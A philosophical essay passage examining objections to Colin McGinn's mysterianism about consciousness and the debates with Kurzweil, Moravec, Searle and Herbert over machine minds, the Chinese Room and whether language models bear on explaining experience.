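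The comparison is imperfect because the quantum rule predicts dots that anyone can count, whereas nobody knows how to write the feel of a pain into an equation. Researchers would also have to rely on people's reports to check the result. McGinn could reply that the missing notation is the concept we cannot form. So the example shows that a theory can be true and usable without making intuitive sense, but not that such a theory is available for consciousness.

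Vlerick and Boudry also give McGinn too little credit. His 1989 argument about perception relies on what readers can imagine, but his principle of homogeneity is about which concepts people can form, and so is about representation. A later argument, which Vlerick and Boudry mention only in a footnote, is also about representation. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn conjectured that human minds understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how these combine. He called this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. We can understand a crystal this way, but he claims we cannot understand a conscious state as a lawlike combination of brain parts. If he is right, we could not construct the true theory, whether or not we would find it satisfying.

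CALM is either too narrow or too broad. When two particles are entangled, a full description of each particle on its own does not determine the state of the pair, so physicists already have a theory that does more than assemble wholes from parts. McGinn might reply that the mathematics of entanglement still consists of elements and laws. But if CALM covers a theory that strange, he needs a further reason to think it could never cover a theory of consciousness.

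The missing concept might also come from research on something other than consciousness. Bevandić, who thinks only our present concepts keep us from understanding consciousness, borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland invented arguments that nobody could ever explain light in physical terms, modelling them on philosophers' arguments about consciousness. They might have sounded convincing before physicists developed the theory of electricity and magnetism, which explained light. Consciousness may not work out the same way, but a list of the methods people now use to study it cannot include concepts that they will develop while working on something else.

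### Whether McGinn's reasons contradict his conclusion

McGinn holds that the mind–body problem has a natural solution, and that humans cannot find it. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, thinks both claims could be true together, since the world need not fit our minds. He argues that the conflict comes from McGinn's reasons for the claim about humans, which include two premises about perception:

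- If P is perceptible, then P is spatial.
- If P is spatial, then P cannot explain the link between brain and mind.

By definition, P explains that link, so P is not spatial, and therefore nobody can perceive it. But McGinn regards Descartes' dualism as supernatural, and Demircioğlu thinks we call it that because Descartes held that nothing spatial could account for the mind. McGinn now holds the same view, so if it makes Descartes' solution non-natural, it should make McGinn's non-natural too.

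Demircioğlu adds that McGinn promised a constructive solution, which would identify a property, P, that links brain states with conscious states. Brain states are spatial. If P is not, it is hard to see what P could have in common with brain states that would let it link them to conscious states.

Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, answers the charge about naturalism with McGinn's suggestion in *The Mysterious Flame* that space is not what we take it to be. Creatures who could think in only two dimensions would not see how an apple could fit into space, but the apple would still be in space. Likewise, consciousness and P may belong to real space while lacking the height, width and solidity we associate with space. Işıkgil also points out that Descartes denied that any property of the brain could explain the mind, whereas McGinn says an unknown property does.

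That difference is enough to answer the charge that McGinn is a dualist in disguise. Işıkgil concedes, however, that a Cartesian soul might fit into this enlarged space just as well. In her earlier thesis she also found a problem with a non-spatial go-between. We would still have to explain how the spatial brain could produce non-spatial experience, and also how it could have a non-spatial property.

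The defence also weakens McGinn's argument for closure. If P belongs to real space, then his premise that nothing spatial could explain consciousness holds only for space as people now imagine it. Einstein already changed that idea when he described gravity as the curvature of space and time, which nobody can see or properly picture. McGinn would have to show that people could never make the further change needed to explain consciousness. He can keep his two claims consistent, but his argument about perception no longer establishes that P is permanently out of reach.

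### Why assume there is a natural link?

Flanagan, Dennett and Patricia Churchland think McGinn gave up on science too soon. Garcia, who is sympathetic to substance dualism (the view that the mind is a separate thing from the body), makes a different objection in *Minds sans Miracles* (2000). He agrees with McGinn that mind and matter look utterly different, and asks why we should then believe that a hidden natural property connects them.

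McGinn's evidence is that brain injuries change people's experience and that every known mind comes with an organic brain. Garcia replies that a dualist can accept both facts, because a separate mind could still interact with a brain. These facts are also the correlations that McGinn says need explaining. Garcia also argues that McGinn's two main claims undermine each other. The more completely the nature of consciousness is hidden from us, the less right we have to say that it necessarily depends on the brain.

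Part of this is unfair. People can have excellent evidence that one thing depends on another long before they understand why. In the 1840s, surgeons used ether to make patients unconscious without knowing how it worked. Garcia also makes too much of McGinn's remark that he would not be amazed if consciousness turned out not to need an organic basis, reading it as an admission that minds might depend on brains only by accident. McGinn was describing how sure he was, and someone can be unsure whether 1,009 is prime without suggesting that it is prime by accident.

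Garcia does find a weakness in McGinn's standard for a solution. In *The Mysterious Flame*, McGinn says that a solution would make it as obvious that the brain produces consciousness as it is that bachelors are unmarried. The effects of ether and brain damage do not suggest a connection this tight, because they would be the same if a basic law of nature linked brain states to experiences, with nothing further to explain it. In that case, there would be no hidden answer beyond human understanding. McGinn thinks such a law is implausible, but his theory requires him to rule it out, which he has not done.

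### Certain and probable closure

None of these critics shows that humans can explain consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted McGinn's argument but not his conclusion. Their distinction defeats the claim that closure is certain, because McGinn has not excluded a true theory that people can use without finding it intuitive. The claim that closure is probable survives this objection, as well as Kriegel's and Demircioğlu's. Garcia's objection weakens that claim, because any doubt about whether a hidden explanation exists also makes it less likely that there is one we cannot reach.

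McGinn needs evidence that our limits include the problem of consciousness. Critics who call closure an intuition overlook his premises, but he does rely on intuition here. In his recent essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn proposes a "law of biological closure", which holds that every organism is good at knowing some things and bad at knowing others. Human attention, memory and eyesight have limits, and so does our ability to follow long sentences and proofs. He thinks the most likely reason is that evolution does not favor abilities that use resources without bringing a benefit.

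The law is plausible, and it makes it likely that some truths are beyond us, but it gives much less reason to think that the truth about consciousness is one of them. Understanding quantum theory didn't help our ancestors survive either, yet humans arrived at it with abilities that evolved for other purposes. McGinn allows for by-products of this kind in a footnote, and says we have to consider case by case the areas that remain closed. Many of his examples are also limits that people get around with telescopes, written records and computers.

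A 2025 preprint, *The Impossible Problem of Consciousness*, criticises McGinn's original argument for mysterianism but defends the view on other grounds. It draws a parallel with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, then there are statements the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. This gives a precise sense in which someone can state a question but be unable to settle it with the methods available. But a mathematician understands both possible answers to such a question, and can often settle it by adding a new axiom. McGinn claims that we could not understand the answer to the problem of consciousness at all, and Gödel's theorems give no example of that.

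## Replies from AI researchers and commentators to McGinn on Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil expects engineers to build conscious machines whether or not anyone explains consciousness first. McGinn reviewed two of his books, in 1999 and 2013, and a roboticist and a neuroscientist each wrote a letter objecting. Since then, fluent language models have changed the examples that people on all sides can cite.

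### The two reviews

McGinn's review "Hello, HAL", published in The New York Times Book Review on 3 January 1999, covered Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Hans Moravec's *Robot* and Neil Gershenfeld's *When Things Start to Think*. According to Tech Monitor, McGinn judged Kurzweil's book the best but criticised all three for relying too much on the Turing test. A machine passes this test if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. McGinn called the test an application of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should deal only with observable behaviour, and said that even psychologists had abandoned that doctrine. He also objected that the books assumed we could build a conscious machine although we know little about how brains produce consciousness.

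McGinn's complaint about the test is fair if consciousness is supposed to consist in passing it, but Kurzweil seems to treat passing as the best evidence we can get. In a 2014 review of Kurzweil's later book *How to Create a Mind*, Anthony Campbell describes Kurzweil as holding that if a machine behaves just like beings we regard as conscious, we cannot legitimately ask for more. But behaviour is weaker evidence in a computer than in other people, who also have brains like ours.

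One later critic objected that McGinn doubted what the books said about consciousness but accepted their extraordinary technical claims more or less at face value. Kurzweil had calculated, for example, that computers would overtake the human brain in computing power in about 2020. McGinn did not need to dispute this, since he thinks we would not know how to make a machine conscious however much computing power we had. AI has since advanced so far that his acceptance of the forecasts looks more sensible now than it did at the time.

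The second review, "Homunculism", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 21 March 2013 and was much harsher. It covered *How to Create a Mind*, in which Kurzweil argues that thought is pattern recognition. McGinn explains the theory in an extract that Berfrois reprinted as *Mind Out*. Kurzweil thinks the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers that all work in much the same way. Some detect the horizontal bar and two slanting lines of an A, another combines these into the letter, and others combine letters into words. After APPL, the system needs less evidence to identify a smudged shape as an E. If this is all that thinking involves, a machine with the right recognisers would have a mind.

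Big Think's *Why True AI Sits on a Far Distant Shore* summarises one objection, that pattern recognition may explain perception but not abstract thought. Recognising a face does seem very different from working out what follows from an assumption. But networks that learn patterns from text can now reason about abstract subjects. In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026) calls AI's latest advances in mathematics "staggering". This supports Kurzweil's general idea more than his theory of the brain, because these networks are not built from millions of identical recognisers for lines, letters and words.

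### Moravec on the Chinese Room

In his review "Hello, HAL", McGinn relied on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols with one another. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to pass back sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote to the newspaper four days after the review. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, Moravec (1999) complained that McGinn had called this argument "devastating", and said that computer scientists find it absurd.

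Moravec estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years, and billions of scratch notes, to produce one second of intelligent conversation. If the man completes one step every second without resting, the figures are as follows:

- A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 50,000 years is about 1.6 trillion seconds.
- One second of talk therefore takes about 1.6 trillion steps.
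- A one-minute conversation takes 3 million years.

This was a reasonable guess. A language model that uses 100 billion learned numbers for each word does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce it. People speak two or three words a second, so a second of speech would take this model about half a trillion operations.

Moravec thought that any understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols across the mountain of paper, not in the man. The scale of the process helps his argument, because few people have a reliable intuition about trillions of steps in which the man does only what a tiny part of a computer does. Readers of Searle's story probably imagine someone with a rule book and a few cards instead, and it seems obvious that nothing in such a room understands Chinese.

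But it doesn't follow from the numbers that the paper understands anything. A weather simulation may also take trillions of steps, and nobody thinks it understands the weather. Moravec needs to say which patterns amount to understanding, but in his letter he says only that scientists routinely find meaning in patterns. A pattern in a computer's memory may stand for a number, a sound or, in a robot, a belief. McGinn could reply that it stands for these things only because programmers interpret it that way.

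Moravec mentioned a related objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a mind exists wherever someone could interpret a pattern as a mind, then a sufficiently elaborate interpretation would find minds in the moving particles of a rock. Putnam took this as a reason to abandon the view, but Moravec accepted that rocks contain such minds. He could have avoided this conclusion, because a functionalist can require the parts of a system to cause one another's changes in the right way and to respond differently to different input. A program that answers questions meets this condition, but a rock does not, because it does not give different answers to different questions.

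Moravec (1999) says more about experience in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He suggests that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and that this gives it an inner life. This inference needs more support, since anyone can write a one-line program that prints "I am in pain". Moravec would say that only a properly constructed mechanism counts, but then he would need to explain how its construction gives it an inner life.

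### Kurzweil's answer to Searle

Kurzweil does not appear to have published a direct reply to McGinn. Campbell notes that *How to Create a Mind* mentions McGinn only in passing and leaves out his main claim. Kurzweil answered Searle in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books. The letter defends the kind of machine that McGinn doubts anyone knows how to build, but it does not discuss cognitive closure.

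Like Moravec, Kurzweil argued that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the notes. He compared the man to a brain cell: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Searle replied that the man has no way of getting from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole system therefore has no way either.

This last step does not follow. In "Homunculism" McGinn insists that people understand things and their neurons do not, so he accepts that a whole can understand what its parts do not. He therefore cannot infer from the man's lack of understanding that the room lacks it too. He would need a separate reason to think that the room, unlike a person, is not the sort of thing that understands.

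Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing, arguing that a computer model of a stomach cannot digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that an artificial stomach could, and that he meant devices of this kind, which he called "functionally equivalent" re-creations. Searle found the phrase ambiguous, since it could mean a machine that really produces conscious states or one that only behaves as if it were conscious, the way a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person without having the same thoughts.

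The stomach example suits Kurzweil because we know what digestion does to food and can check whether a device does it. We have no such check for consciousness. Kurzweil concedes in the same letter that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience, which is close to McGinn's own view. Searle allowed that hardware with a different chemistry might be conscious if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

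Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain in microscopic detail partly avoids McGinn's objection. An engineer who copied everything would also copy McGinn's unknown property P without having to identify it. But Kurzweil wants to copy the brain's functions in another material, so he has to choose which features to keep, and he cannot be sure that P is among them.

### Do brains process information?

In "Homunculism", McGinn also objected to how neuroscientists describe the brain. They write in textbooks that parts of it "process information" and "send signals", but McGinn thinks only people do such things. The homunculus fallacy is the mistake of crediting part of a person with what only the whole person does, and is named after a little man imagined inside the head. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013), a blog post that approves of the argument, quotes McGinn as saying that nobody has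 observed information passing through the brain the way scientists have observed chemicals there. He says the brain by itself no more processes information than the heart does.

Joe Herbert, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at Cambridge, agreed with McGinn about Kurzweil's book but not about neurons. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that groups of neurons do recognise, read and understand things, although neuroscientists cannot yet explain how. He compared the brain's production of the mind with the way wings enable flight. He also argued that signals between neurons are information even though scientists cannot decode them, just as overheard Polish contains information even though he does not understand it.

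McGinn replied that both examples supported his own view. He argued that wings enable a bird to fly, but it is the bird that flies, and that Polish carries information because somebody can understand it, even if Herbert cannot. He concluded that all information is information to some conscious agent. He accepted describing the brain as involved in information processing, as people might describe a telephone network, so long as they remembered that the description depends on the conscious people connected to it.

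McGinn is right about Polish, because its sounds have meaning only through the people who speak it. Tree rings would have been a better example for Herbert, because they recorded the ages of trees before anyone existed to count them.

Scientists also have a precise sense of "information" that does not require anyone to understand it. In 1948, the engineer Claude Shannon showed how to measure the information that a signal carries about something by how much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a line is equally likely to move up or down, which is one bit of uncertainty. A neuron that fires for every upward movement and never for a downward one carries the whole bit. If it responds correctly nine times out of ten in each case, it carries about half a bit:

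1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

Researchers can estimate this from recordings of real neurons. McGinn's claim that information needs a conscious agent is therefore false in this sense of "information", though it may be true of information that means something to someone.

By Shannon's measure, hearts carry information too, since a heartbeat carries information about how hard someone is exercising. Herbert can answer that a heart's job is to pump blood, whereas the brain's main job is to receive signals and respond to them. This justifies saying that neurons process information, but it does not show that they read or understand, because Shannon's measure does not measure meaning.

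The wings example is less decisive than McGinn thinks. Wings don't fly, but they do produce lift, and saying so is not a fallacy. Processing information may be like producing lift rather than flying, in which case a part of the brain can do it.

McGinn also allowed scientists to describe neurons in mental terms, as a loose shorthand, when the neurons' activity directly accompanies a mental act, but he called this unjustified otherwise. This rule would be awkward in practice. In the monkey experiment that Flanagan discussed, it is useful to describe some neurons as carrying information about the movement shown to the eye because the monkey's experience does not reveal that movement.

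If information always requires a conscious agent, as McGinn holds, then explaining consciousness as information processing is circular, and Kurzweil's project fails from the start. Shannon's definition removes the circularity. But Kurzweil would still have to explain how processing signals gives rise to experience, and even Herbert, who thinks the brain produces experience this way, admits that nobody knows how.

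### Language models and experience

Chandra Sripada of the University of Michigan thinks recent AI has made the mind less mysterious. *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (Sripada, 2026) uses "mysterianism" for near-complete bewilderment about how our most important mental abilities work. One such ability is saying something new that suits the situation. If you saw a clown juggling iPhones on your way to class, you would immediately have many things to say, and no simple list of rules seems able to predict them. Noam Chomsky thought we understood this ability no better than Descartes had, and that science might never explain it. Jerry Fodor was just as pessimistic about general reasoning, because what a person concludes may depend on anything else they know.

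Language models now do both. Sripada points out that researchers can inspect a working model, damage parts of it, retrain it and compare it with others, but does not claim that building something is the same as understanding it. The models show at least one way a physical system can produce flexible language, and Sripada thinks human minds probably use some of the same principles.

This is good evidence against pessimism about language and reasoning, but McGinn's main claim is about experience. He already thought language would be easier to explain than pain. A model's ability to talk sensibly about pain does not show how anything comes to feel pain, or whether the model feels any. The comparison still weakens McGinn's case somewhat, because he took the distinction between problems and mysteries from Chomsky. If Chomsky and Fodor were too quick to suggest that science might never explain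 language and reasoning, we should be more cautious when someone says the same about consciousness.

Experts disagree sharply about whether AI systems have experiences or soon will. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. In 2023, David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Others, including Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Schwitzgebel concludes that we will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before we know which side is right. McGinn similarly thinks an engineer could not tell whether an attempt to build a conscious machine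 had succeeded, but he thinks this ignorance may be permanent, whereas Schwitzgebel is predicting it for the near future.

Many of the doubters appeal to biology. *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, divides their argument into two steps. They first name a biological property that ordinary AI systems cannot have, then argue that consciousness requires it. Seth proposes autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually rebuilds its own materials. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests metabolism, though he offers little argument that consciousness needs it. McGinn also leans towards an organic property, but he thinks nobody can identify it, so he cannot complete even the first step.

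### Could a machine find the answer?

McGinn defines cognitive closure relative to a kind of mind, so a problem that is closed to humans might be open to an AI. Campbell reports that in *The Mysterious Flame*, McGinn speculates that understanding consciousness would take superhuman mental powers, which genetic engineering might provide. Campbell adds that Kurzweil's supercomputers could presumably provide them too. But on McGinn's 1989 argument, greater speed and memory would not help a machine that formed its concepts as we do.

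In *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025), Fangfang Li and Xiaojie Zhang argue that no machine could get around the limit entirely. They imagine a machine that learns about the world only through a panel of signal lights. It forms its concept of a football, for example, by noticing which groups of lights predict one another. If it can also recall its past signals, it will form a concept of those signals. But it cannot explain the signals in terms of footballs or anything else outside, because it built those concepts out of the signals. Li and Zhang think these recalled signals are what we call experiences. They conclude that the limit applies to any system able to represent its own signals, and does not come from the way humans happened to evolve.

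Li and Zhang's argument concerns what a system can explain about itself. It doesn't show that another system couldn't explain those signals, and someone with a wiring diagram could say what turns each light on. They would reply that the diagram doesn't convey what green feels like to the machine. But they also claim to explain why such a machine has experiences at all. If they are right about that, humans can already understand the answer to McGinn's main question, and only the particular feel of green can't be explained.

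An AI might face other obstacles. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they may have inherited many of our concepts and our confusions. If McGinn is right that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of seeing colour, an AI that felt nothing could not grasp the concept of any experience. An AI that had experiences might still be unfamiliar with ours.

If an AI produced a theory of consciousness, people could test parts of it without understanding it, for example by checking whether it correctly predicted what patients would report when surgeons stimulated their brains in new ways. If people could learn the theory from the machine, McGinn would be wrong, even though no human had discovered it. If the theory kept passing tests and nobody could understand it, he would have much better evidence for cognitive closure than he has now, but someone would still have to show that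 the theory's concepts were the obstacle and not just its length.
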